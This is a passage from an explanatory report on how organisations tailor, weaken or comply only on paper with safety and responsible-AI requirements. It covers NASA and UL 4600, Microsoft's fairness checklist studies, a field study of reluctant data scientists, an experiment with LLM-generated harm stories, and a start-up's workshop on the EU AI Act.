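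NASA may already hold much of the data. Its centres have to keep measurements of software quality for Classes A to C, and its approved matrices record which requirements each project dropped. Until someone compares the two, the case for NASA's procedure rests on its design, which makes departures visible and lets someone outside the project refuse them. Hospitals generally didn't do this when staff shortened the surgical checklist.

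### UL 4600 and the list of prompts

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, uses a long list differently. The developer writes a safety case, as BAE Systems did for the Nimrod, and the standard provides a very large number of prompts about what to cover, such as unusual road users, dirty sensors and maintenance mistakes. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the original drafting, has described the prompts as a way of asking design teams "did you think of that?"

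The prompts come in four grades. A developer can't set aside a mandatory prompt, and can set aside a required one only by arguing that it doesn't fit the vehicle. The developer must give a written reason for leaving out a highly recommended prompt. Prompts in the lowest grade are optional. An independent assessor then examines the case.

An ordinary checklist requires only a tick, but UL 4600 requires the developer to explain why the evidence shows that a hazard is under control, and to deal with hazards that the prompts don't mention. A team could still mechanically write a weak sentence under each prompt, but an assessor could challenge what it wrote. UL 4600 focuses more on whether the argument that remains after an exception is sound, and NASA's procedure focuses more on who may approve the exception.

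The standard's flexibility is also its main weakness. It sets no maximum crash rate and requires no driving test, so much depends on the assessor's judgement, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same vehicle. Supporters reply that nobody yet knows enough about autonomous vehicles to write a sufficient fixed test.

More generally, people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook the rest, as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has pointed out for years. Detailed prompts help by raising hazards that the developer might prefer not to discuss. Independent assessment can also help if the assessor reads the evidence, which the Nimrod's assessor did not do.

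## Microsoft's AI fairness checklist

Microsoft's AI fairness checklist, published in 2020, consists of prompts, as UL 4600 does, but no independent assessor examines a team's answers. It covers harms such as working worse for some groups of people, stereotyping them, or giving them fewer opportunities. The researchers who developed it consulted people who build AI systems and published what those people wanted and feared.

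The idea for the checklist came from Hanna Wallach, who led an internal Microsoft working group on fairness. People kept asking her for a software tool that would find and fix unfairness automatically. According to Microsoft Research's *Fairness and interpretability in AI*, she was listening to a podcast about checklists when she realised that these people really wanted a structure for thinking about the problem.

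### Writing it with 48 practitioners

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) cite aviation as a warning in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists that pilots used, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped or bundled items that seemed redundant, and sometimes missed critical actions. Similarly, few existing AI ethics checklists appeared to have involved practitioners, and most consisted of yes-or-no questions.

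The researchers recruited 48 people from 12 technology companies. Fifteen were product or program managers, 13 were data scientists or machine learning engineers, and five were software engineers. The rest included designers and consultants.

In 14 interviews, the researchers asked how people currently found fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some Microsoft colleagues drafted a first version from existing lists and earlier research. It had six stages, each with six to fourteen items.

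Two rounds of 90-minute workshops with 38 people followed. Participants used notes to suggest changing, adding or removing items, and coloured dots to mark items that would be especially easy or hard to do. The researchers revised the list after each round. In the second round, they also showed participants storyboards of good and bad ways a company might introduce the list.

The second round had 19 workshops for 21 people, so most had only one participant. That was a reasonable way to collect comments on wording, but it couldn't show whether the checklist would start discussions within a team, as it is supposed to.

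### From the first draft to the final list

The final list has 25 numbered items, most of them divided into steps. An invented example shows how a team would use the list to build a speech-to-text product.

1. **Envision.** The team works out who will use the product and who else it will affect, and considers whether it should exist. It then has to "scrutinize resulting system vision for potential fairness-related harms to stakeholder groups". It might realise that the product could fail people with strong regional accents.
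2. **Define.** The team chooses its data and sets fairness criteria. It might decide that no accent group's error rate may be more than three percentage points above the average.
3. **Prototype.** The team documents its data, tests the prototype against the criteria and asks affected people for their views. "If system prototype fails to satisfy fairness criteria, revise system accordingly", the text reads. If the team can't fix the problem, it must document why and "consider aborting development".
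4. **Build.** The team repeats these checks on the version it plans to release.
5. **Launch.** The team takes part in public benchmarks, sets up a way to handle complaints and makes sure it can withdraw the product.
6. **Evolve.** The team monitors the product in use and revises it as needed.

In this example, the team chose the three-point limit itself and could have chosen ten. It has to set the limit before testing, which makes it harder to pick one that the product has already met. But "acceptable (levels of) deviation" appears again among the things to consider during testing, so a team under pressure could revise the limit at that stage.

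Microsoft's final checklist suggests 13 times that a team abort development or deployment and three times that it withdraw a live system, but each suggestion begins with "consider". As with NIST's "consider disclosing", a team can comply without taking the suggested action. One item has the team escalate harms from certain sensitive or adversarial uses to leadership, but it doesn't specify what leadership must then do.

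The 2020 paper quotes four items from the first draft, which allows a limited comparison with the final version. The final version split "Envision system purpose and scrutinize for potential fairness issues" into separate steps for describing the system's role in society, looking for harms and revising the plan. It also replaced the vague "issues" with harms to particular groups, with types such as stereotyping and poorer service. "Define fairness criteria" became "Define and scrutinize fairness criteria", while "Assess fairness criteria" appears unchanged as a heading.

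These changes make the items more specific and, if anything, more demanding. But four items are a small sample, the draft may have had further notes under each one, and the paper doesn't report what the researchers deleted. The totals are also inconclusive, because the draft had between 36 and 84 items and the final list has either 25 or about 50, depending on whether each step counts separately.

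### What practitioners asked for

Some of the practitioners' requests would change only when or how a team does the work, while the rest would change how much the checklist requires or what happens to a team that ignores it.

| Request | What it changes | In the final checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the stages of product development | Format | Yes, as in the first draft |
| Tie items to meetings that teams already hold | Timing | Yes |
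| Provide templates and examples | Format | Only a few pointers, such as to standard ways of documenting data |
| Let each team customise the list | Stringency, in either direction | Yes |
| Make fairness part of how executives judge managers | Stringency (raises it) | No |
| Give staff a way to halt a release | Stringency (raises it) | No, teams only "consider" stopping |

Several of these people wanted a stricter system than the one they got. One product manager imagined a vice-president receiving a quarterly list that rated each manager green, yellow or red on fairness. Several participants compared a checklist to the "big red button" used in software security. Another product manager recalled that teams at first wouldn't delay a launch over accessibility problems but now "definitely block shipping".

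Requests about format and timing mostly went into the checklist. Requests that would have made it enforceable depended on company leaders, because the researchers couldn't give junior staff the power to delay a launch. The checklist could therefore look as if engineers had weakened it, even though some of the people consulted had asked for more enforcement.

Practitioners also expected to struggle with some items. Most thought it would be hard to consult people from affected groups because they lacked the resources or a good method. Several said the same about monitoring fairness after launch, even on teams that already tracked revenue and speed. Madaio and colleagues kept both requirements anyway. Four of the six stages in the final list have teams seek outside views, and the other two cover complaints and feedback.

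The researchers listened to complaints about difficulty but didn't treat them as reasons to delete an item, unlike the hospitals that dropped the conversations from their surgical checklists. This was probably easier because nobody had to adopt the list. A manager who needs every team to comply by a deadline would feel more pressure to remove the hard parts.

### What they feared

Box-ticking was the main worry. A data scientist recalled that people had treated security checklists as proof that they were "good", but "they were not good". A product manager said teams could easily game any item with a numerical target. Another participant thought the way companies reward product managers encouraged them to look as if they had done the right thing.

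The checklist therefore has no numerical thresholds, and Microsoft Research says its designers left them out on purpose. A single number for every product would make little sense, because a three-point gap in error rates might be tolerable in a dictation app but unacceptable in a system that screens job applicants. But without thresholds, somebody has to judge whether the work is good enough, and the checklist leaves that judgment to the team.

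Pressure to work quickly was another obstacle. A software engineer whose competitors released something new every week said, "I get paid to go fast". A product manager said that when a team runs short of time, the first things to go are "the ones that aren't official processes", and thought that making fairness work official would protect it from being cut.

People also feared for their careers. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for raising concerns when no formal step called for them. A designer described senior staff telling a room full of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about the effect on their careers. Participants hoped a checklist would make it normal to raise a problem, so nobody would look like a troublemaker. That would help people speak up, but it wouldn't give them the authority to fix anything. The participant who felt like a squeaky wheel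 could write a list of questions for colleagues, but had no power to enforce it across an organisation of a thousand people.

### Customising the list

Microsoft tells teams in the checklist that they will probably need to "add, revise, or remove items". Unlike NASA, it doesn't require them to give a reason or get approval. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks at what making these changes involves.

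Researchers interviewed 13 people from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants described a recent project, then went through the checklist and adapted it to their work while thinking aloud. They also sketched how their team had customised such a list, or how it would. Only three had used this checklist before, and seven had never used one at work. Much of the study therefore records what people expected to do.

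Participants mostly talked about adding and rearranging items. A data science manager who worked on health projects said that teams add concerns from their own field, such as the US rules on patient information, to a standard list. A policy adviser wanted to break up the six stages and regroup the items by theme. A product manager who had used the checklist asked whether teams could skip stages that weren't relevant to them.

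The policy adviser also wanted to fit fairness into existing privacy reviews, because people were tired of reviews. This would probably make the work more acceptable, but Madaio and colleagues warn that it could lead teams to treat fairness as part of privacy. For example, a face recognition system could protect everyone's data and still work badly for people with dark skin.

Rewording the items was harder. The same adviser loved the prompt about who a system gives power to and who it takes power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "What's something actionable?" Someone would have to turn the question into a task, such as interviewing ten people whom the system might disadvantage. A team could finish that task and never return to the original question, or it could drop the question as too vague. The study includes no count of which items people removed, so it can't show whether AI teams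 drop open-ended prompts as hospitals did.

### The work of adapting a list

Madaio and colleagues call all this "articulation work", a term for the planning, coordination and persuasion that let other work happen. A product manager has to ask the data scientists which items apply. Somebody then turns those items into tasks, assigns them, sets deadlines and finds the money. The researchers argue that employers and coworkers undervalue this work compared with writing code. They didn't measure the hours it took, which matters because a busy team may take those hours from the checks themselves.

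The effort may have benefits of its own. The data science manager's team discussed its ethics checklist at the start of each project. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to that discussion, where it had agreed that it needed those details to measure unequal effects. A consultant who designed systems for clients thought such lists mainly raised awareness, and that the completed form mattered less. If so, a company that gives every team a ready-made list may save time but lose some of the learning.

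However, this manager had used Deon, a checklist from the company DrivenData, so the study's clearest account of a team using a checklist in practice is not about Microsoft's.

Nobody was sure who should decide that an item was complete. The product manager who had used Microsoft's checklist wanted a trained adviser with enough authority to review the answers and question whether a project should go ahead. The data science manager worried that if a compliance officer required the checklist for every project, people would "just do it as busywork". An outside reviewer makes it harder to get away with a weak answer, but may also lead teams to write whatever will satisfy the reviewer. The manager also said that the list was useful only with people who engaged "in good faith", and didn't know how to get others to do so. Nearly everyone in both studies had volunteered through mailing lists, social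 media or personal contacts, so the studies provide little evidence about staff who would rather avoid such work.

### Evidence on use and harm

Participants in the 2020 study described what they wanted from a checklist, and those in the 2024 study described how they would adapt the resulting checklist. Both studies are good evidence about what makes a checklist acceptable to people who already take an interest in fairness. Neither measured whether the checklist made any product fairer, and they don't show how often teams complete it, whether it changes their decisions, or whether it reduces harm.

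Madaio and colleagues called their work a first step and planned to try the checklist with teams in pilot studies. They modelled it on checklists in structural engineering, which make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. Microsoft lists structural engineering among the fields where checklists have had "well-documented success", but Madaio and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there was little research on how well structural engineering checklists work.

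A later study gives some reason to doubt that one discussion leads to more. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) helped teams plan tests that compare a system's performance across demographic groups. Seven teams attended two workshops, two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged them to continue planning in between, but none had discussed the topics again by the second workshop. These teams weren't using the checklist, and a few weeks is a short time, but they had volunteered and had already spent 90 minutes on the subject.

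The same lack of evidence affects most tools of this kind. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications about 27 tools, chosen for variety. Most of the publications tested whether people found a tool easy to use, and only four directly discussed whether it was effective.

Berman and colleagues also question the assumption that a good tool should fit into the way people already work. Companies adopt responsible-AI tools because their usual way of working misses some harms, so a tool that never changes it may not achieve much. The same concern applies to the fairness checklist's use of existing meetings. A team is more likely to remember an item that comes up at a scheduled launch review, but a half-hour review with a full agenda doesn't leave enough time to consult the people whom the product might harm.

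### The checklist since 2020

The checklist is now mainly of historical interest. The 2023 blog post *Responsible AI at Microsoft* listed it among the company's tools, but the 2026 version of Microsoft's *Tools and practices* doesn't. Teams may still use it, and there are no public figures on how many ever have.

Microsoft's teams work under its Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for every AI project in the company, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*. The second version requires teams to complete an impact assessment early in development and go through it with designated reviewers. On paper, this is stricter than the checklist because every team has to do it and someone else reads the result. A better measure of its strictness in practice would be how often reviewers send an assessment back or stop a project.

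Changes in AI development have also made the 2020 list harder to follow. Its six stages suit a team that designs a system from scratch and chooses its own data. Many teams now build on another company's large model, and Madaio and colleagues point out that these teams may not know what data went into it. Such a team can still test its product on different groups of users, but it can do little about the items on collecting training data. It has to delete them or hope that the model's developer did that work.

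## Data scientists who ignored a responsible-AI programme

The studies of Microsoft's fairness checklist relied mostly on volunteers. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, give a better idea of how less interested staff treat such tools. They spent months observing an unnamed technology organisation that was trying to get its data scientists to do responsible-AI (RAI) work. Most of those they observed did as little as they could.

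### What the organisation offered

The organisation wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI practices and had a governance team to make this happen. The governance team wrote templates, workflows and training modules, and broke tasks down into steps. It also coached data scientists, explained the purpose of the work, followed their progress and answered questions. It brought in outside help, including the researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, who had originally planned to improve the templates and checklists.

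Between April and November 2023, the researchers sat in on three meetings of the governance team, eight meetings of project teams and four working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They interviewed two people from the governance team and three data scientists from different projects, and talked informally with two developers. They observed about 22 hours of work in total. The organisation didn't allow recordings, so the researchers relied on more than 50 pages of notes.

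### What the data scientists did

One data scientist completed only the part of a system design template on tracing data sources, which she needed for her work at the time, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. One team filled in its responsible-AI assessment templates after finishing the work, only to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use the templates only if someone made her.

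Project teams hardly discussed responsible AI, even in meetings to which they had invited the governance team. The researchers heard it come up once, in passing. After several of these meetings, they asked a data scientist about possible concerns, who immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". When managers asked directly for responsible-AI work, data scientists did the minimum needed to comply.

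Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Most well-known stories about AI bias involve race or gender, so people whose projects involve neither may assume they have nothing to worry about and overlook risks to privacy or safety. This guess is plausible. The data scientist who saw no concerns may also have been right, since the researchers don't describe the project or report checking it for harms. Even so, answering without any thought is a bad sign, because the same person would probably give the same answer about a riskier project.

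Staff clearly weakened this programme in practice, although nobody had removed anything from the templates. A client who received a completed template could not easily tell that the team had written it too late to affect the product.

Nahar and colleagues concluded that even a well-supported programme needs buy-in from staff, and that more procedures or "forced compliance" were not the answer. The study supports the first claim better than the second, because the organisation doesn't seem to have forced anyone to do much. The researchers couldn't test whether refusing to release products without a reviewed assessment would have made the data scientists take the work more seriously or just made them better at filling in forms.

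The researchers also saw only one organisation, and only its meetings and working sessions, so they may have missed informal discussions of risk at staff desks. Even so, they directly observed what people did with a set of requirements, which is rare in research on responsible AI.

### The people who test the tools

Nahar and colleagues call people who already want to do responsible-AI (RAI) work "RAI champions", whether or not it is their job, and everyone else "non-champions". Most of the people who help researchers design or evaluate RAI tools are probably champions, because studies advertised as being about RAI attract people who care about it.

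A company can therefore consult practitioners carefully, as Microsoft did, and still produce a list that is acceptable only to the people it consulted. They may ask for clearer wording or better templates, which would help someone who already intends to do the work, but the data scientist who skipped the fairness section had clear instructions and didn't see why it mattered.

### Stories about the project's own risks

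The researchers tried to address this by showing people short fictional stories about harm that their own system might cause. They called these "sticky stories", after *Made to Stick*, a business book about why people remember some ideas and forget others. They also drew on a theory of adult learning in which people re-examine their beliefs when they encounter something that doesn't fit them.

In one example, a company uses AI to schedule repairs to its lifts. The system gives low priority to a lift that hardly anyone uses, but a disabled employee named David depends on it. The lift breaks down and traps him for hours. The system does not use race or gender, and its designers could easily have seen it as a harmless way to save on maintenance.

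A sticky story is supposed to have five qualities:

- **Surprising:** the harm is one that the reader would not have expected.
- **Concrete:** it has named people and specific events.
- **Severe:** the consequences are serious enough to deserve attention.
- **Relevant:** it concerns the reader's own system.
- **Diverse:** the stories as a group cover different people and different types of harm.

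The researchers found that a language model given a single prompt tended to write generic stories, often about race and gender again. They built a longer process around OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is an old model by now:

1. The user describes the system, its purpose and a typical use.
2. The software starts from a fixed set of harm types, such as unequal access to opportunities.
3. The model lists people whom the system could affect, including unlikely ones. For a film recommendation service, these might include producers whose films nobody gets to see.
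4. It adds details such as age or ethnicity, then writes a story for each combination of person and harm.
5. It writes the stories again, using its first attempts as examples of what to avoid.
6. The software sorts the results into ten groups by similarity and picks from the five smallest, which are the most likely to contain something unusual.
7. The model makes these stories more concrete and severe, while a second model checks them and can send them back up to three times.
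8. The model chooses the two most severe stories.

To check the process, the researchers generated 120 sticky stories and 120 ordinary ones for 15 kinds of AI product. GPT-4o rated 78% of the sticky stories and 35% of the ordinary ones as surprising. It rated fewer of the sticky stories as relevant (89%, compared with 98%) because some were too dramatic to relate to easily. A model judging its own stories is an obvious weakness, but a researcher who separately rated 30 stories mostly agreed with it, except on severity, where GPT-4o overrated the ordinary stories.

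### The experiment with 29 practitioners

Nahar and colleagues then tested the stories on people they recruited through LinkedIn, Twitter and a Slack group for data scientists. They advertised a study of how people evaluate machine-learning models, without emphasising responsible AI, and used a survey to screen out people with a strong interest in it. They got 291 responses and ended up with 29 usable participants, who each received a $35 gift card.

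Each participant spent about an hour with a researcher, working on a project of their own. They filled in two parts of Microsoft's impact assessment template, one on how a system allocates resources and opportunities, and the other on stereotyping and demeaning outputs. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each participant either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones of about the same length, which GPT-4o had written from a single prompt. Participants could ask for more stories.

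The ordinary stories are a good comparison because they separate the effect of sticky stories from the effect of reading any story. They also control for any improvement on the second task that comes from practice, since both groups had the same practice. The table gives averages per person.

| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
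| Minutes on second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Categories of harm found in first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Total categories over both tasks | 1.54 | 2.19 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with ordinary ones, and added more than four times as many new categories of harm. The second figure overstates the effect, because the sticky-story group had found fewer categories in the first task and so had more left to find. Over both tasks, it found about 40% more categories than the other group. The difference in new categories was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each person's first result, so the uneven start probably doesn't fully explain it.

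The researchers also recorded what participants said as they worked. One who built code-generation tools said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest", and spent two minutes on the first task without listing any harms. This participant found one of the sticky stories very implausible, but then acknowledged that a model could work worse on code that wasn't written in English. A participant in the other group asked whether they could "just copy and paste" a story into the form.

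Seven participants worked at companies that already required responsible-AI assessments, and they followed the rules without much enthusiasm. They are the closest match to engineers who face a mandatory list. The three who read ordinary stories gave routine answers, while the four who read sticky stories thought harder about the risks. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that people who are used to treating assessments as a formality can still do better work on the same form.

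The five champions in the experiment did about equally well with either kind of story. If the researchers had recruited only champions, as many earlier studies probably did, they might have concluded that the kind of story made no difference.

### More engagement with the same demands

Both groups had the same template, and nobody shortened it, softened its wording or excused anyone from a section, yet one group did much more with it. This is some of the best evidence that an organisation can make a requirement more acceptable without making it less strict. The hospitals that cut discussion items from their surgical checklists, by contrast, gained acceptance by requiring less of staff.

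However, the researchers counted the categories of harm that people identified without scoring how probable each harm was, so a harm didn't have to be real or likely to count. The stories also supplied ideas, so readers could list more harms without thinking much harder, although the researchers saw only people with ordinary stories trying to copy them. The researchers acknowledge that time is an ambiguous measure too, because people also slow down when they are confused.

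Finding a harm doesn't prevent it, either. One participant planned to filter offensive comments out of the training data and said they would be motivated to do so because it was "pretty painless". It is less clear what they would do about a harm that took three months to fix.

In the final version of the paper, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that they emailed all 29 participants two months later to ask what they had done since. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories mostly described specific changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read ordinary stories reported little. People who had changed something were probably more likely to answer, and nobody checked whether the changes had happened.

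The participants may also have been easier to persuade than the staff in the field study. Only two of the 29 openly dismissed responsible AI, and nine were new to it and mostly keen to learn. All 29 had agreed to spend an hour talking about evaluating their models while a researcher watched. The researchers haven't reported trying the stories at the organisation where the data scientists had ignored everything else.

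Using the stories regularly could be harder still. Nahar and colleagues expect people to grow numb to extreme stories if they see them often, and warn that an unrealistic one could make the whole subject seem irrelevant. They also accept that extra time is a drawback in companies that reward fast releases. If a team spends 17 minutes on a section instead of eight, the extra time adds up over a long checklist. Nahar and colleagues therefore present the stories as an addition to existing tools, and want each story to come with practical next steps to choose from.

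### How typical the organisation was

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI in companies. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025, so they don't include the story experiment. Three of the nine reviewers worked on that experiment and two others helped create Microsoft's fairness checklist, so the review isn't a fully independent check on either.

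Companies have adopted many responsible-AI practices since 2019. In early studies, fairness testing usually depended on a motivated individual, and some developers found biases by accident. Since about 2023, researchers have more often found specialist jobs, internal policies and regular testing procedures. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

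Responsible-AI practices can appear more widely adopted than they are. The organisation in the field study had a governance team, templates and training, so it would have counted as a success in a survey of company policies. Deng and colleagues cite the 2024 interviews about Microsoft's fairness checklist as a sign that practitioners now build such lists into their work, but most of the people interviewed had never used that checklist.

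More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe too few staff, short deadlines and managers who resist anything that delays a launch. Many who care about the work fear that it is turning into box-ticking because they don't have time to do it properly. Lack of time may also explain what happened in the field study, where teams worried far more about client deadlines than about responsible AI. A vivid story might change a data scientist's mind about the risks without giving them more time to address them.

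More than 100 papers report that responsible-AI tools and rules don't fit people's work. In one survey of over 1,000 senior executives, companies struggled to apply published guidelines because these didn't correspond to particular stages of development. Practitioners in healthcare wanted tools that took account of clinical guidelines, and people building chatbots wanted ways to assess whole conversations. These practitioners mostly wanted more specific requirements, which needn't be weaker. Only 19 of the papers proposed something designed for a particular product, industry or stage of work. Better tailoring might not have made the programme in the field study work, since its staff already had step-by-step instructions and coaching.

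Deng and colleagues also warn about "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a rule without changing what it builds. They think this may already be happening in responsible AI. Legal scholars have described the same pattern in how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law, and later in privacy. Deng and colleagues want regulators to ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. A team that filled in its template after finishing the product could still invent a justification, but it would struggle to show what it did about the risks. Practitioners say the prospect of regulation helps them get money and staff, whatever engineers think of particular legal duties.

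### Mostly interviews

The evidence is broad but not very strong. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some used more than one of these methods. Only two used controlled experiments, and three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it.

Researchers therefore know a lot about what practitioners say and much less about what they do. In surgery, this gap was large, and researchers needed observers and cameras to find it. Interviews are a good way to learn why people find a requirement unreasonable but a poor way to learn how often they skip it, particularly when the people who agree to an interview tend to be those who care. The number of papers that mention a problem isn't a reliable measure either, because many studies of similar people can share the same bias.

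Deng and colleagues think the field has documented the obstacles well enough and should now build remedies and test them in working companies over longer periods. They note that most of the studies concern older machine learning systems, which sort or predict things, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI. They especially want studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the speed and stakes of the work may affect how staff treat safety requirements.

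## A start-up's engineers rate the EU AI Act's requirements

Companies rarely let outsiders watch their engineers deal with rules on AI. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) had this access for *Engaged AI Governance* because Jarvers is the AI governance officer at the company they studied, a start-up that makes AI products for industrial training and support. About ten people there work in development and related jobs. The researchers wanted to see what happened when the engineers went through the requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems, for themselves.

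The Act bans some uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. General-purpose models have separate rules and their own code of practice. The start-up's products weren't high-risk, but its leaders decided to prepare in case later ones were. The company was already certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard with 38 controls. That standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, while the Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log.

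### From the law to 14 requirements

The researchers picked out the parts of the Act that mattered most to developers, at most ten articles and an annex on technical documentation. They condensed these into 14 requirements in six groups, drawing on Jarvers's earlier consultations with legal scholars. Jarvers then met the company's chief technology officer twice to adapt the list to its products. Papakyriakopoulos, who has no tie to the company, reviewed the work each week.

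In this first reduction, the researchers left out requirements that mainly concern a company's leaders, such as governance structures and resource allocation. They also left out external verification, including conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the Act before it goes on sale, and market surveillance, in which authorities check products afterwards. They set these requirements aside for separate treatment and didn't present meeting the 14 as full compliance.

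That division of labour was sensible, since engineers can do little about market surveillance. But it means they never rated the duties that give outsiders the most power over the company.

### The workshop

Eight people attended the workshop in November 2025: three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner. It lasted 90 minutes, the most the company's leaders would pay for, and took place during a planning session that remote staff were attending anyway.

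After a short presentation, the participants split into three teams, each taking two of the six groups of requirements. The teams wrote down what the company already did, what it needed and what it could do next. Then everyone placed the ideas on a chart of impact against effort, discussing each one until they agreed.

| Group | Requirements | Where participants placed them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Technical documentation | Low impact, high effort |
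| Data governance | Data governance | Low impact, high effort |
| Risk management | Risk management | Low impact, high effort |
| Transparency | Disclosing changes, interpretable design, telling people they are dealing with AI, marking AI-generated content | In or near high impact, low effort |
| Performance evaluation | Logging, metrics and validation, robustness, cybersecurity | Mostly high impact, high effort |
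| Human oversight and monitoring | Design for oversight, instructions for use, monitoring after release | In or near high impact, low effort |

The chart shows what participants thought of each requirement, but nobody measured the requirements' effect on harm. Participants had to agree on a single position, so the chart omits any differences between their views.

The researchers turned the ideas into actions for all 14 requirements, so none was dropped for ranking low. With the technology officer, they made a 12-month plan and put the tasks into the system that engineers used for their other work. A low ranking could still delay a task, though. In a survey after the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources, and a company this small can easily keep postponing a task that nobody values.

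### Three kinds of reaction

Some requirements matched what the team already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system after release. The engineers wanted similar logs to find out what had gone wrong when a customer reported an error. Disclosing changes and marking AI-generated content also fitted the company's plans.

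The company thought it already met other requirements. Its chatbot told users that they were dealing with AI, its security measures followed a standard it had adopted for business reasons, and its designers had deliberately kept users involved in producing the results. The company partly met a few requirements, such as robustness, which also overlapped with work the team wanted to do.

The engineers saw the remaining three requirements as overhead. They considered technical documentation a burden to write and keep current. They already looked for risks while debugging, testing and reviewing code, and thought a formal risk-management process would mainly serve auditors. Data governance confused them because they built on models that other companies had trained, and they couldn't tell which duties applied to them.

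The workshop seems to have improved some people's attitudes. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and another hadn't realised how much the law had in common with the company's own interests. When asked how the company should handle new requirements, four participants wanted developers and the governance officer to decide on and implement them together, two wanted developers to help implement them, and none wanted only to be kept informed.

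These answers are weak evidence of a lasting change. Participants answered before they left the room, in a survey that asked for their names, and their answers went to a colleague whose job was to promote governance. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, because it had two relevant certificates, its managers were willing, and most of the list had no immediate legal deadline.

### Three requirements eight weeks later

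The researchers reported what happened to three requirements over the next eight weeks, one for each kind of reaction.

Implementing logging took two developers about 32 hours. They ran into a technical problem on the first day, and the technology officer gave them only one more day because a customer deadline was close. They finished in time, and an engineer said the team could now trace exactly what had caused an error when a customer reported one.

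However, the logs record only which customer organisation used the AI, not which person. For certain high-risk systems, the Act also requires a record of who verified the results. The start-up may never make such a system, and tracking individuals could create a privacy problem. Still, the team built the part of the requirement that helped with debugging and left out a part that would help an outsider work out who was responsible for a mistake.

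The disclosure requirement took about two hours. Jarvers's company found that the chatbot's name, icon and introductory message already made clear that it was AI, so the company recorded this conclusion in a file and changed nothing. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the company was judging its own product, and a team short of time has a reason to decide that it already meets a requirement.

For the technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system's architecture with them, which took about eight hours. The diagrams cover only part of what the Act requires. Doing more was risky because the European Commission still hadn't published the Act's simplified template for small companies. The developers rated the documentation's value beyond compliance as "negligible".

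### Duties that mainly help outsiders

According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, participants kept asking who benefits from each requirement. They gave high ratings to requirements that help users or the engineers themselves, and low ratings to those that seemed mainly to help auditors and regulators. The researchers conclude that engineers are likely to treat the second kind as box-ticking.

Data governance doesn't fit this explanation well. It includes examining data for bias, which protects the people a system makes decisions about. It ranked low at least partly because the engineers couldn't work out what to do. Clearer guidance might fix that, but it wouldn't give them a reason to value documentation written for somebody else.

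Verification duties may be most useful to the people who had no say in the ranking. Engineers already know how their system works, so they learn little from a diagram of it. A regulator, a customer or a person harmed by the system starts with almost no information and can't tell a careful company from a careless one. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* that, under the Act, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must show that the system meets the other requirements. If a company dropped the documentation, outsiders would find it harder to check everything else, including the requirements that engineers liked.

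A careful team may also be right that verification doesn't improve its own product. Much of the benefit comes from exposing teams that haven't done the work, and those teams have even less reason to rate verification highly.

If a company kept only the requirements that the start-up's engineers placed in the high-impact groups, it would keep 11 of the 14 and lose technical documentation, data governance and risk management. The list would be only about a fifth shorter, and engineers would probably comply with more of it, but outsiders would have much less information for judging the system. This is a good reason to have someone outside the project approve omissions, as NASA does.

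Still, not every document is useful, as the Nimrod safety case showed. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside oversight needs evidence, and suggest presenting documentation to engineers as a way to understand and improve their own system. That might work for some requirements, but it doesn't seem to have worked for the architecture diagrams, which the developers helped to make and still considered nearly worthless.

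Other companies have similar trouble with verification. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU who work on machine-learning systems or compliance. Teams usually wrote documentation after doing the work, and it soon went out of date. One engineer's team traced where its data had come from only "when something goes wrong". A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language.

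The interviews also suggest that verification can help the teams that dislike it, by exposing faults they would want to know about. When they prepared for audits, some found that their colleagues' documents described the same data in conflicting ways. Others realised that they could show recent test results but couldn't reconstruct what had happened at every step. The sample was small and came largely through professional contacts, so it can't show how common such discoveries are.

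### How the law has changed since the workshop

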